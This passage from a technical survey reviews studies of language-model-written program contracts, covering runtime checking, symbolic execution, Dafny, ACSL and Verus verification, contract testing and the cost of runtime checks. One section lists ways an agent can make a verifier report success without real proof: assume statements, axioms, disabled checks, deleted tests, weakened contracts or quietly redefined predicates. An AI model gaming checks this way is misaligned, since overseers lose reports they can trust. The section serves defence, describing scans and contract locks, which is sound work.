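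Le-Anh and colleagues then trained the model on assertions that had held on correct programs and rejected most mutants. Its correctness rose to 0.81 and its completeness to 0.68. Qwen2.5-Coder dates from 2024, and such scores go out of date quickly. Zhang and colleagues tested a different task, writing contracts for a Python library. The untrained Qwen model's first attempt passed the tests 3.6% of the time, mostly because it misused the library, while GPT-5.5's first attempt passed 83.8% of the time.

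Assertions inside a loop serve much the same purpose as loop invariants. In testing, a programmer can delete an assertion that fails on a correct run, but a proof may need a correct clause in its place.

### Contracts drawn from tests and from working code

Tests are another record of what a program should do, and a model can generalise them into runtime checks. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) did this for four large Java systems. One test in ZooKeeper, a coordination service for distributed systems, adds a child to a node, removes it and confirms that the node has no children. From this test, the model wrote a check that keeps its own record of each node's children, updates it whenever the program adds or removes a child, and compares it with the real set. The check caught a planted fault that ZooKeeper's own test suite had missed, which made the node always report an empty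 set.

From 400 tests, Claude Sonnet 4 produced 334 checks that passed a first round of validation, and 300 of these reported no violations when the system's whole test suite ran. Souza and colleagues then looked at 1,822 ZooKeeper mutants that the selected tests had executed but not detected. With the new checks turned on, the same tests detected 26 of them, or 1.4%.

That rate understates how well the checks worked, because it counts mutants that did not change the program's behaviour. The researchers examined 30 of the missed mutants and found 18 of this kind. If the sample is typical, only about 740 of the surviving mutants were real faults, and the checks caught roughly 3.5% of all real faults. The other 12 mutants were missed because the tests never triggered the faulty behaviour, not because the checks were too weak, which suggests that better inputs would have helped more than better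 contracts.

Souza and colleagues also measured false alarms by running ZooKeeper and Cassandra, a database, under simulated network faults. In ZooKeeper, 169 of about 5.5 million calls to the checks failed, and in Cassandra none of 37,600 did. These rates per call are very low, but each of ZooKeeper's 80 checks ran separately for five minutes, so an operator who turned them all on together might see about 169 false alarms in five minutes. The checks also slowed the four systems by 2.7% to 40.3%.

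In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues at Google (2026) used contracts more loosely, as a plan for writing tests. An AI agent wrote preconditions and postconditions in plain English for each file, then wrote tests from them. On 90 past bugs from Google's systems, its tests caught 63.2% over five attempts, compared with 53.4% for an agent that wrote tests directly. On a single attempt, the figures were 41.1% and 36.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

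The tests caught the bug in 54.9% of runs when the English contract covered the behaviour that the bug had broken, and in 19.4% when it didn't. This doesn't prove that the contract made the difference, because a bug that is easy to describe is probably also easy to test for.

In 110 runs, the contract covered the broken behaviour but the tests still missed the bug. The most common reasons were overly simple inputs (37 runs) and scenarios the agent skipped (36). In another 20 runs, the tests executed the faulty code but did not check the result strictly enough. An executable contract could have helped in those 20, because it checks the result of every call, but in most of the others it would have needed better inputs. Tufano and colleagues gave the agent the fixed code, so it never had to work out the correct behaviour from a faulty program.

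### Giving the contract to a tool that chooses its own inputs

In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) tried postconditions like these in CrossHair, a symbolic execution engine for Python. Such an engine runs a function with symbols in place of actual inputs and tracks the conditions for taking each branch. A solver then looks for values that make an assertion fail. Pex, the test generator for C#, works similarly.

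CrossHair falls between a runtime checker and a static one. It follows the program's execution but considers any input that the declared types allow, and it reports a concrete input when it finds a violation. A run that finds no violation is a much weaker result than "verified" in Dafny, because CrossHair often runs out of time before covering every path and so proves nothing.

One example is a function that returns the largest prime factor of a number `n`. Its description restricts `n` to non-prime numbers greater than 1. Using the nl2postcond method, a model had written a postcondition requiring that the result divide `n` and that no whole number from 2 up to the square root of the result divide the result. This postcondition is weak because it doesn't require the factor to be the largest. For 12, it accepts 2 as well as the correct answer, 3. The correct function satisfies the postcondition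 in every test, but CrossHair reported a violation at `n = 1`. This is a false alarm caused by the assertion's failure to exclude 1, which has no prime factors and is ruled out by the description.

Richter and Wehrheim's alternative, NL2Contract, asks the model for a full contract, with preconditions as well as postconditions. Python has no built-in way to mark a precondition, so the model writes a wrapper function. In outline, with `is_prime` standing for a test of whether a number is prime, it looks like this:

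```
def largest_prime_factor_contract(n: int):
    try:
        assert n > 1 and not is_prime(n)        # requires
    except AssertionError:
        raise ValueError("precondition failed")
    result = largest_prime_factor(n)
    assert n % result == 0                      # ensures,
    ...                                         # and so on
    return result
```

An invalid input raises a different kind of error from a wrong result, so a tool that looks only for assertion errors will ignore `n = 1`.

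The experiment used 164 Python problems that have reference solutions and reference preconditions. Three models each wrote ten contracts per problem with each method, without seeing the solution. A contract counted as sound if it satisfied two conditions. Let Pre and Post be the model's contract, V the set of inputs that the function is meant to handle, and f the correct function:

- for every x: if Pre(x), then x is in V
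- for every x in V: if Pre(x), then Post(x, f(x))

The contract must admit only intended inputs, and the correct function must satisfy the postcondition on every input the contract admits. Richter and Wehrheim gave CrossHair 60 seconds to find an exception. They also ran each contract on the problem's ordinary tests, which averaged about 775 per problem. The table shows the chance that a single contract passed.

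| Model | Postcondition only, on tests | Postcondition only, with CrossHair | Full contract, on tests | Full contract, with CrossHair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 13.0% | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 13.4% | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | 59.1% | 11.5% | 73.6% | 66.7% |

On tests, GPT-5's postconditions look almost as good as its full contracts. Under CrossHair, about one in eight survives.

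Most of this drop came from missing preconditions. Between 76% and 82% of the bare postconditions failed because they accepted an input that the reference precondition excludes, compared with 10% to 12% of the full contracts. When the researchers added the reference precondition to both, the full contracts scored only about ten points higher than the bare postconditions.

However, part of the gap is specific to Python. Only 92 of the 164 problems have a precondition that goes beyond the types of the inputs, and 104 don't declare all their types. At least 20 percentage points of the failures must therefore involve inputs of the wrong type, such as a word where the function expects a number. A Java or Rust compiler would reject most of these inputs, so a missing precondition would probably cause fewer false alarms in those languages.

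Richter and Wehrheim also measured the contracts' strength, using mutants that ChatGPT had written as faulty answers to the same problems. CrossHair caught 69% to 74% of the mutants when it used the full contracts that had passed as sound, and 11% to 13% when it used the bare postconditions. But CrossHair missed some faults that the contracts covered. When the researchers ran the contracts on inputs known to trigger each fault, 39.5% of GPT-5's contracts were sound and rejected every mutant. That share fell to 29.9% when CrossHair searched for the inputs itself.

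### Real bugs, searched for and tested for

The last part of the experiment used faulty human-written solutions to programming exercises. Richter and Wehrheim gave the models' contracts to CrossHair and to Pynguin, a coverage-guided generator of random tests. The table shows how many of 31 bugs each tool caught with at least one of a model's contracts.

| Model | CrossHair, postcondition only | CrossHair, full contract | Pynguin, postcondition only | Pynguin, full contract |
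|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | 4 | 14 | 7 | 7 |

Even with hand-written reference contracts, CrossHair could confirm only 19 of the bugs, so 14 is a good result, though it is based on the models' best attempt. A single full contract led CrossHair to the bug in 35% to 39% of cases, and a single bare postcondition did so in 4% to 7%.

Most of CrossHair's alarms were false with only a postcondition and real with a full contract. Pynguin's alarms were also more often real with full contracts, but preconditions made little difference to the number of bugs it caught. It spent much of its time trying to satisfy them.

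With full contracts, CrossHair, which searched for inputs, caught about twice as many bugs as the tool that generated them at random. This is one of the closest available comparisons between running and analysing the same model-written contracts. But CrossHair is not a deductive verifier, and the programs were short exercises whose published solutions the models may have seen in training.

### Why a missing precondition matters more in static checking

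Meyer's rule that a missing precondition means "True" explains most of the difference. Using the same V and f, suppose the correct function satisfies a postcondition on every input in V but breaks it on some input outside. The two kinds of check then amount to this:

tests: for every x in T, Post(x, f(x)) holds

static checking, with no precondition: for every x of the right type, Post(x, f(x)) holds

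People who write tests usually know what a function is for, so they don't test a prime-factor function on 1 if the description rules it out. The test inputs are therefore all valid, the runtime assertions pass, and nobody notices that the precondition is missing. A solver has only the contract to work from. Without the precondition, the contract also covers invalid inputs such as 1, and the solver searches for the inputs on which the code violates it.

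The important difference is who picks the inputs. A random test generator also has no information about V, so it raises false alarms for the same reason. In a released program, the callers pick the inputs. If a caller passes 1, a runtime check with the precondition reports a fault in the caller, and a check without it reports a fault in the function. Something is wrong in either case, but without the precondition somebody may try to repair a function that has no fault.

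A false alarm can also hide a real bug. One of the exercises converts a time on a 24-hour clock into the angles of the clock's hands, and the faulty solution did not account for times from 12:00 onwards. GPT-5's postcondition, used without a precondition, required every angle to be at least 0 and less than 360 degrees, which is enough to expose the fault. But CrossHair reported a violation for the time -1:-1:-1, where the faulty and correct solutions behave identically. When a precondition limited the inputs to valid times, CrossHair reported 12:00:00, which triggers the actual bug.

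Sometimes it is unclear whether an alarm is false or real. The description of one square-root function specified an error smaller than a given limit, but the reference solution only kept the error at or below the limit. For the square root of 2 with a limit of 0.25, it returned 1.5, whose square is 2.25, so the error was exactly 0.25. CrossHair flagged the reference solution, and Richter and Wehrheim reported the inconsistency to the maintainers of the collection, since only they could decide whether the code or the description was wrong.

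Models seem fairly good at writing preconditions when asked. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) had 24 models write full preconditions and postconditions for 40 newly adapted tasks. The models did better on preconditions, though none got every task right. The preconditions were also easier. Only 19 of the tasks had one, and ten of those were simple expressions without a universal quantifier, while 28 of the 40 postconditions needed nested quantifiers, loops or recursion. Adding automatically generated tests also exposed wrong answers that had passed the hand-written tests.

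A precondition can also exclude too much. If a model required `n > 100` for the prime-factor function, neither kind of checker would examine the function on numbers up to 100, and a fault there would go unreported. The definition of soundness above allows this, and even allows a precondition that no input satisfies. A static checker would report a caller that might pass an excluded number, but only if that caller is also verified. A model can therefore easily remove an alarm by strengthening the precondition, whether the alarm is false or real.

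## Model-written programs that passed a verifier and were still wrong

Once a deductive verifier has proved that a program satisfies its contract, checking the same contract at runtime adds very little, because a check can fail only if an input breaks the precondition or one of the proof's trusted assumptions is false. Finding a verified program that does the wrong thing requires a source of right answers other than the contract, such as hidden tests or a second contract.

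### Verified without a postcondition

Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt another team's pipeline, published in 2025, in which a model turns a programming problem into a Dafny program and revises it until the verifier accepts it. Dafny then compiles the program to Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for every problem in three benchmarks and ran the accepted programs on the benchmarks' tests.

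| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Accepted and tested programs that failed the tests | 6.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

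The last row is calculated from the published pass counts and leaves out 292 accepted programs that did not compile to Python or did not fit the test harness. The failure rate is 6.5% on HumanEval and 21.8% on HumanEval+, which adds tests to the same problems.

The prompt, copied from the original pipeline, contained an example without a postcondition. This may be why so few programs had one, although the experiment didn't isolate the prompt's effect. The example puts the expected answers in `expect` statements in the main program. The verifier assumes these statements hold, and only the compiled program checks them. For about nineteen in twenty accepted HumanEval programs, "verified" therefore meant roughly that the program terminates and stays within its arrays, which is useful to know but doesn't show that its answer is right. Vempaty and colleagues object to summarising the pipeline by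 its acceptance rate, but they don't consider this a defect of the pipeline itself, which worked as designed.

The fourth row of the table comes from an automatic check called the ensures-binding gate. The pipelines write the specification and the implementation to separate files, and the gate accepts a method only if at least one of its postconditions refers to a predicate or function defined in the specification file. The check takes under ten milliseconds and catches cases in which the model defined the right answer but never used that definition in the contract.

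This gate can reject a good contract. The postcondition `r == 2 * x` describes a doubling function completely, but the gate rejects it because it mentions no separate definition. The gate also accepts a postcondition that refers to a predicate defined as "true", which guarantees nothing. The 1.9% therefore does not measure the share of programs with a meaningful contract. The 5.3% is more reliable, because a method with no postcondition guarantees nothing about its result.

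Programs with a postcondition failed the tests more often than programs without one, by 14.0 percentage points on HumanEval, 6.5 on LeetCodeDataset and 9.4 on LiveCodeBench. The model chose when to write a postcondition and may have done so mostly on harder problems, so these differences don't show that writing postconditions makes code worse.

### Verified against a specification, and still failing tests

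Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own stricter pipeline, VCG. One agent splits a problem into components, and other agents write each component's specification, code and proof. A component must pass the verifier and the gate, match the worked examples in the problem statement, and compile. In the Rust version, every component has to meet these conditions, so no unverified code connects them.

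Some fully verified solutions to problems from two Rust benchmarks failed hidden tests. On MBPP-Rust, a set of basic problems, 124 of 1,080 verified solutions (11.48%) failed. On the LeetCode part of VeriContest, a benchmark for verified Rust, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed. Fewer than a quarter of the LeetCode attempts were fully verified, so the second rate probably describes the easier problems.

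A failed test does not by itself show what went wrong. The most obvious explanation is a weak contract, but the fault could also be in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the wrapper that passes inputs and outputs between the tests and the program. The program could have run out of time, or the benchmark's expected answer could be wrong. The published totals do not show how common each cause was.

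Evaluating the postcondition on each failing output would help narrow down the cause. If the postcondition holds for the wrong output, the contract is too weak. If it doesn't hold, the compiled program did something the proof ruled out, which suggests a fault in the translation or another trusted assumption.

A smaller Dafny study reports the same kind of failure but not how often it occurred. Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, spent about 350 hours writing 60 verified Dafny solutions to problems from the UVa Online Judge, a programming-contest site. They then gave 11 of the problems to seven models with downloadable weights. The best model, Gemma 4-31B, produced programs that Dafny accepted for 10 of the 11 problems, with up to ten rounds of repair.

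The researchers also ran verified programs on inputs from uDebug, a site where contest programmers share difficult test cases. They found "several instances" in which a model had passed the verifier with a weak contract, for example by returning a constant that satisfied the contract. They give no count, and their main success rates measure only acceptance by the verifier.

A wrong program can easily pass the verifier if its postcondition is too weak. In one problem, the program must count the whole numbers x from 0 to L for which ax² + bx + c is divisible by d. The hand-written postcondition defines the answer as the size of the set of all such numbers. A model could instead write the postcondition `0 <= result <= L + 1`. The correct count satisfies this, but so does 0, so Dafny would accept a program that returns 0 for every input.

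### Contracts that describe the fault

A verifier can also accept faulty code because the contract describes what the faulty code does. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They used 1,403 short C programs that people had submitted to programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. They gave each program and its problem statement to three models with reasoning modes switched off, and asked for a contract and loop invariants in ACSL without saying whether the code was correct. Frama-C's verifier then tried to prove that the code satisfied the contract.

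For a faulty program, a contract that captures the problem statement should make the proof fail. The table shows how many proofs succeeded instead.

| Model | Faulty programs verified (of 903) | Contract fitted to the faulty code | Contract merely weak | Correct programs verified (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 | 48 | 35 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 69 | 36 | 33 | 78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 27 | 6 | 126 |

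Of the 185 wrong acceptances, 111 came from contracts fitted to the faulty code and 74 from contracts that were simply too weak. GPT-5.5 had the fewest wrong acceptances, but four-fifths of them came from fitted contracts.

Wang and colleagues sorted the contracts by compiling them into runtime checks with E-ACSL and running each faulty program on up to 40 contest tests. They classed a verified contract as weak if its checks let through at least 60% of the runs that gave a wrong answer and stopped at most 10% of the runs that gave a right one. They classed the other verified contracts that they could test adequately as fitted to the code.

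The automatic labels this rule produces may undercount contracts that copy a fault. A proved postcondition should hold on every input that the precondition admits, so a postcondition that copied the fault exactly would never stop a run, and the rule would label it weak. The runs that E-ACSL did stop probably had inputs that the precondition wrongly excluded, or arithmetic that overflowed.

The researchers also classified 50 contracts per model by hand. Among the wrong acceptances in those samples, they judged 48 contracts to be fitted to the code and 27 to be weak, which supports the main finding. The manual and automatic labels agreed only moderately.

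A correct program from the same study suggests why fitted contracts pass verification. It counts the cells in a diamond-shaped figure of order n by returning `2*n*(n-1)+1`. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a postcondition that repeated this formula, and the prover accepted it at once. Given the problem statement as well, it defined the count recursively, with order n adding 4(n − 1) cells to the previous order. This definition is closer to the problem statement, but connecting it to the formula takes induction, and the prover failed. If the formula in the code had been wrong, a postcondition that repeated it would have been just as easy to prove. A pipeline that keeps generating new contracts until one verifies will therefore tend to select contracts that copy the code.

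Wang and colleagues tried to counter this by having the models work out the contract from the problem statement before they saw the code. That alone barely changed the number of faulty programs that received a contract judged faithful, which went from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 attempts across the three models. Adding rounds of revision, which a model acting as judge could end even though the proof had failed, raised the total to 799. For GPT-5.5, however, the revisions lowered the number from 256 to 251.

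A failed proof was not good evidence that the contract had exposed the fault. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.5's contracts failed to verify on 694 faulty programs, but the researchers judged only 235 of those contracts faithful to the problem. They judged 156 wrong and could not classify the other 303, some of which may have been good contracts too complex for the test.

### What an acceptance was worth

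Those figures also show how much a successful proof should change someone's mind about a program. Let q be the share of programs that are faulty, a the chance that the verifier accepts a faulty one, and b the chance that it accepts a correct one. Then:

share of accepted programs that are faulty = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

With GPT-5.5's contracts, the verifier accepted 3.7% of faulty programs and 25.2% of correct ones. At those rates, if 10% of programs were faulty before verification, about 1.6% of the accepted ones would be. With GPT-5.4-mini's contracts, it accepted 9.2% of faulty programs and 14.6% of correct ones, which would lower the faulty share only from 10% to 6.5%. Almost two-thirds of the programs in the experiment were faulty, so with GPT-5.4-mini's contracts the verifier accepted more faulty programs than correct ones.

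Wang and colleagues compared their method with HoarePrompt, in which a model describes the program's state in ordinary language at successive points in the code and then judges, without a proof, whether the program meets the requirement. On 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the faulty ones, so it was about 14 times as likely to accept a correct program as a faulty one. On the full set, a proof of GPT-5.5's own contract was about 7 times as likely for a correct program as for a faulty one. The samples differ, and HoarePrompt used more than four times as many tokens as the basic prompt. Still, when the same model has to write the contract after seeing the code, a proof can be weaker evidence of correctness than an informal reading.

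These were human mistakes in contest programs. A model's own mistakes might mislead it more, because it may misread the problem the same way twice. They might also mislead it less, if its code contains fewer subtle errors.

### Testing a contract with right and wrong answers

Because the fault is in the contract, researchers have started to test contracts directly. Post2Exe, a tool from the VeriContest benchmark, runs a postcondition on outputs known to be right or wrong.

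Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's full set of checks to the 1,316 verified LeetCode solutions that had passed their hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed every check, which include Post2Exe and a test of whether the precondition is equivalent to the reference. The proofs for the other 781 did not establish what the benchmark required. Such a program may be usable today, but if an agent later introduces a fault while editing it, the verifier may accept the faulty version too.

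Contracts in Verus, a verifier for Rust, are harder to run because they can refer to mathematical sets and unlimited sequences that ordinary Rust code lacks. Verus's `exec_spec` mechanism compiles some contracts into Rust, provided that each "for every" ranges over a finite interval. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) extended the mechanism to sets, multisets, maps and conditions on several variables at once.

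Their evaluator first inserts a test case into the program as an assertion and tries to prove with Verus that the contract accepts or rejects it. If Verus can prove neither, the evaluator compiles the contract and runs it on the case. The original `exec_spec` also proves that the compiled code matches the contract. Agarwal and colleagues dropped that proof because it could fail even when the compiled code worked. Their test results therefore also depend on the unproved assumption that the compiled code matches the contract.

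A complete test of a contract needs four kinds of case. One example contract is for a search that returns the first position of a value in a sorted array, or -1 if the value is absent.

| Test case | The contract should | A contract that gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | admit it | requires each element to be larger than the last, so it excludes arrays with repeats |
| Invalid input | exclude it | leaves out the requirement that the array is sorted |
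| Right output | accept it | makes no provision for -1 |
| Wrong output | reject it | accepts any position of the value, not only the first |

Correct outputs are easy to collect because every correct program produces them. Useful wrong outputs are harder to find because they must be plausible, since even a poor contract will reject an absurd answer. Agarwal and colleagues took theirs from Codeforces, a contest site where participants try to "hack" each other's programs by finding inputs that make them fail. The hacked programs had passed the site's official tests, so their wrong outputs are plausible mistakes. The 581 problems had an average of 55 wrong outputs each.

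In the experiment, agents wrote contracts from the problem statement alone, with a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all the tests on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%, and three open models on 21.5% to 25.5%. Many of the open models' failures were contracts that did not compile.

GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the evaluation had used only valid inputs and correct outputs. About a quarter of its contracts that accepted everything they should therefore also accepted something they shouldn't, and such contracts can lead a verifier to accept a wrong program.

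GPT-5.3-Codex wrote faulty contracts even for problems it could solve in ordinary Python. Of the 187 problems for which it wrote a faulty contract and also attempted a Python solution, it solved 153 correctly. The model was also an unreliable judge of contracts. When asked to assess 191 of its own faulty contracts that compiled, it approved 49.

### Comparing a contract with a reference

Tests cover only some inputs and outputs. In VerusEval, Wang and colleagues also tried to prove that a generated contract means the same as the benchmark's reference contract. If the generated contract consists of precondition P and postcondition Q, and the reference of P₀ and Q₀, the comparison takes four proofs:

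| Proof | What it establishes about the generated contract |
|---|---|
| P₀ ⟹ P | it covers every input that the reference covers |
| Q ⟹ Q₀ | it guarantees at least as much as the reference |
| P ⟹ P₀ | it covers no extra inputs |
| Q₀ ⟹ Q | it guarantees nothing extra |

The first two of the four checks matter most for preventing a verifier from accepting a wrong program. If both succeed, any program that satisfies the generated contract also satisfies the reference contract. Of the model-written contracts that Verus had accepted with their code, 69.4% passed the first two checks and 46.8% passed all four.

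When the concrete tests and a search for vacuous contracts are also counted, 42.3% of the 7,081 accepted files passed every check and 53.5% failed at least one. Many of the flagged contracts may still be correct, because over half of the flagged files failed only an attempted proof, with no counterexample to confirm a difference. Only 104 files had a vacuous contract, meaning a precondition that is never true or a postcondition that is always true, so most of the flagged contracts did guarantee something, though it could not be proved to be the right thing.

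To measure what the concrete tests miss, Wang and colleagues took contracts equivalent to their references and made 943 mutants with known changes.

| Change to the contract | Mutants | Caught by the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition excludes more | 394 | 391 |
| Precondition excludes less | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition guarantees less | 415 | 334 |
| Postcondition guarantees more | 72 | 0 |

The tests caught about four-fifths of the weakened postconditions, which can let wrong programs pass the verifier. Many of the misses came from test cases that violated several requirements at once. In one task, a mutant dropped the requirement that N be greater than zero. Every invalid input in the test suite also had an array whose length did not match N, so the mutant still rejected them all. A suite would catch more mutants if each invalid input violated only one requirement.

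The zero in the last row has a different cause. Verus had already proved that the program met the stronger postcondition, and the correct outputs in the suite came from a reference program that presumably behaved the same way, so none of them could violate that postcondition. Exposing such a contract requires a correct output that differs from the reference program's.

Reference contracts can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues examined 61 suspicious ones from their 762 tasks and judged 36 to be probably defective. Because they chose the sample for its warning signs, this result is weak evidence about the other references. Twenty of the 36 left out a guarantee. For example, the reference for a function that finds the smallest element of an array did not require the result to be in the array, the same gap that would weaken the contract of `largest`. In that case, the models wrote better contracts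 than the reference used to mark them.

### Tests that the verifier checks without running

Dafny allows another way of testing a contract, which relies on modular checking. Consider this test of `largest`, in Dafny-like notation:

```
var m := largest([5, 1, 3]);
assert m == 5;
```

When these two lines run as an ordinary test, the body of `largest` returns 5 and the test passes, however poor the contract is. The verifier uses only the contract of `largest`, so the same lines become a test of the contract. If the postcondition does not require the result to be in the list, `m` could be 6, and the assertion fails to verify.

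Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) used such tests on 110 Dafny programs in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*. The models received working code, a comment describing it and the test assertions, and had to add the contracts, loop invariants and other proof steps. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, run side by side with verifier feedback, succeeded on 108 programs within eight attempts.

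Of the models' contracts for all 110 programs, 106 were logically equivalent to the experts' contracts. Three of the others had preconditions weaker than the comment required, and one had a postcondition that was too strong. That last program searches an array for a value, and its comment allows it to return any position where the value occurs. The model's postcondition required the first position, which the code does return.

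Ordinary assertions cannot expose this kind of faulty contract, because the verifier can still prove everything it should. Faria and colleagues therefore added negative tests, which are statements that the verifier ought to reject. A search for 3 in the array 3, 2, 1, 3 may return 0 or 3 as the position `k`, so `assert k == 0` should fail. If it verifies, the postcondition is too strong. A call with an invalid input, such as a binary search of an unsorted array, should also fail. If it verifies, the precondition is too weak. After this feedback, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four contracts.

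These results are much better than those from the faulty C programs, and the setting explains much of the difference. The code was correct, so a contract copied from it would usually be correct too. The researchers had also written the tests knowing what the contract should be. Of 165 failed attempts they examined, seven had a body that verified but a postcondition too weak or incomplete to pass the tests. Without the test assertions, the verifier would have accepted those seven.

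### Keeping the assumptions and the contract fixed

An agent that has to make a verifier report success can do so without proving anything useful. In Dafny, it can insert an `assume` statement, mark a claim with `{:axiom}`, switch off checking for a method with `{:verify false}`, or write `decreases *`, which drops the requirement that a loop end. It can also delete a failing test or weaken the contract.

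Faria and colleagues instructed their models not to add unproved assumptions, disable termination checks or remove test assertions. They still recommend that a person inspect the result, and models can ignore such instructions. Automatic scans are a stronger safeguard. Vempaty and colleagues describe AxDafny, a pipeline that scans for missing or trivially true postconditions and for constructs that bypass the proof, then uses a second model to look for other tricks. Vempaty and colleagues' own gate doesn't detect `{:axiom}`, so it also needs a scan like this.

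*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* describes a stricter process, used to verify 37 published algorithms with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. The agent first turns the published description into pseudocode and a contract. A person reviews both, and a tool then locks the contract. After that, the agent may add only ghost code, such as invariants and lemmas. Static checks reject axioms, `assume` statements and changes to the generated program.

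The lock covers every definition that the contract depends on, including those in shared libraries. Suppose the postcondition of a maximum function is `MaxCorrect(nums, result)`, and `MaxCorrect` requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every element. An agent could replace that definition with `result >= 0`. The contract's text would stay the same, so a reviewer who compared only the old and new contracts would miss the edit. With the lock, the tool reports the new definition, and a person has to confirm it.

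A lock also preserves any mistakes in what the person approved. The workflow therefore runs a Python version of the algorithm on random inputs before starting on the proof, and checks the contract each time. This test can reveal a mismatch between the contract and the program, but not a contract that is too weak, because a correct program satisfies a weak contract on every input.

### Which faults running the program recovers

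The table below applies to a program that a verifier has already accepted. It separates running the program with its own contract checked at runtime from comparing its outputs with answers from another source. People often call both "testing".

| What is wrong | Program run with its own contract | Outputs compared with known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong code, with a missing or weak postcondition | silent, as long as the wrong result satisfies the contract | caught if a test triggers the fault |
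| Wrong code, with a postcondition that copies the fault | silent | caught if a test triggers the fault |
| Wrong code, with a precondition that excludes the inputs on which it fails | reports a broken precondition when such an input arrives | caught if the tests include such an input |
| A false assumption about a library, the compiler or arithmetic | caught if it makes an executable clause false | caught if it changes a tested output |
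| Right code with a weak contract | silent | silent; only a wrong output given to the contract itself exposes it |
| A misreading of the request that the known answers share | silent | silent |

The third row is another reason to leave runtime precondition checks on in verified code. In the study of faulty C programs, the automatic sorting labelled a contract as fitted only if E-ACSL had stopped some of the runs, so for those 111 wrong acceptances the runtime checker reported something that the verifier had not. If the cause was a precondition that excluded valid inputs, the message would have attributed the error to the caller, and somebody would still have had to work out that the contract was wrong.

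The right-hand column depends on knowing the correct outputs. Contest sites and benchmarks have them because many people have already solved their problems. For new software, somebody has to decide what the program should return for at least a few well-chosen inputs, and an answer taken from the model that wrote the code may repeat the code's mistake.

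## Measured costs and correct code left unproved

A runtime check uses time and memory on every run while it is enabled, whereas a proof requires solver time and model fees only before release, unless somebody later changes the code. But a proof attempt can also fail on correct code, and the team then learns very little for the time and money it spent.

### The price of a runtime check

The clearest measurements are for E-ACSL, the runtime checker for C. Vorobyov, Signoles and Kosmatov used it to check pointer and array accesses in computation-heavy programs from SPEC CPU, a standard set of speed tests (*Shadow state encoding for efficient monitoring of block-level properties*, 2017). *Runtime Annotation Checking with Frama-C* (Signoles, 2024) reports that the programs took about 17 times as long to run and used 2.4 times as much memory. E-ACSL was about as slow as Valgrind, a common memory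 debugger, and slower than Google's AddressSanitizer, but it needed less extra memory than either.

E-ACSL detected 430 of the 604 defects in a benchmark from Toyota, while Google's sanitizers detected 343. E-ACSL detected none of the 44 concurrency defects, but the sanitizers detected 32 of them.

The SPEC CPU experiment checked memory accesses throughout each program, so a few contracts on a few functions may slow a program much less. For instance, the model-written checks in FlyCatcher slowed Java systems by at most about 40%. But Signoles quotes the designers of Spec#, the C# tool, as calling its runtime overhead "prohibitive". Comparable figures for OpenJML are hard to find.

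Much of E-ACSL's overhead comes from tracking memory. To decide whether a pointer is valid, the program must keep a record, called shadow memory, of what memory it has allocated and initialised. It must update this record whenever that changes, even if only one assertion uses it. In an example from Frama-C's slides, a single assertion about one pointer adds calls that record when the program assigns values to several variables and when it releases them. E-ACSL reduces this work by analysing the program beforehand and tracking only the memory that the contracts might refer to.

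Unlimited integers could also add overhead. A faithful translation of the assertion `x + 1 == 0` uses library calls to create several of these integers, add two of them, compare the result with zero and free the memory. E-ACSL needs these calls only where a machine integer might be too small. Kosmatov and colleagues report that such cases are rare in practice and add no significant overhead.

Saving copies takes time and memory. Checking the frame condition of `largest` requires copying the whole list on entry and comparing the list with that copy on exit, so each call goes through the list two more times.

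### A binary search slowed down by its contract

A "for every" clause runs as a loop, which can take far longer than the function itself. Binary search finds a value among a million sorted elements in about 20 steps. Suppose its contract includes a postcondition that the array is still sorted when the search returns. The runtime checker then has to compare each element with the next:

for every i from 0 to n − 2: a[i] ≤ a[i+1]

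For a million elements, the check takes 999,999 comparisons after every search. Doubling the array adds one step to the search and a million comparisons to the check. For an array of n elements, the check raises the total running time from O(log n) to O(n).

The way a contract is written can slow runtime checking further. Signoles gives a binary search contract whose precondition requires a[i] ≤ a[j] for every pair of positions with i ≤ j. Checking this with nested loops takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million elements. At a billion comparisons per second, one search would take over eight minutes.

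Comparing neighbours and comparing all pairs both establish that a sequence is sorted. The pairwise version usually suits a static checker better because it gives the solver the order of any two elements directly, while deriving that order from neighbours takes induction. However, a contract that works well for proof can be far too slow to check at run time.

Loop invariants have a similar problem. The invariant of `largest` covers all the elements seen so far, so a runtime checker that tests it after every pass rechecks the earlier elements each time. For n elements, checking each clause takes up to about n²/2 comparisons in total, although the function itself needs only n − 1.

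Checking that the array is sorted only when the program builds or changes it, instead of at every search, removes most of the overhead. Eiffel's default setting checks only preconditions, so if sortedness is a precondition of the search, the check would still run every time.

### Stopping a live service

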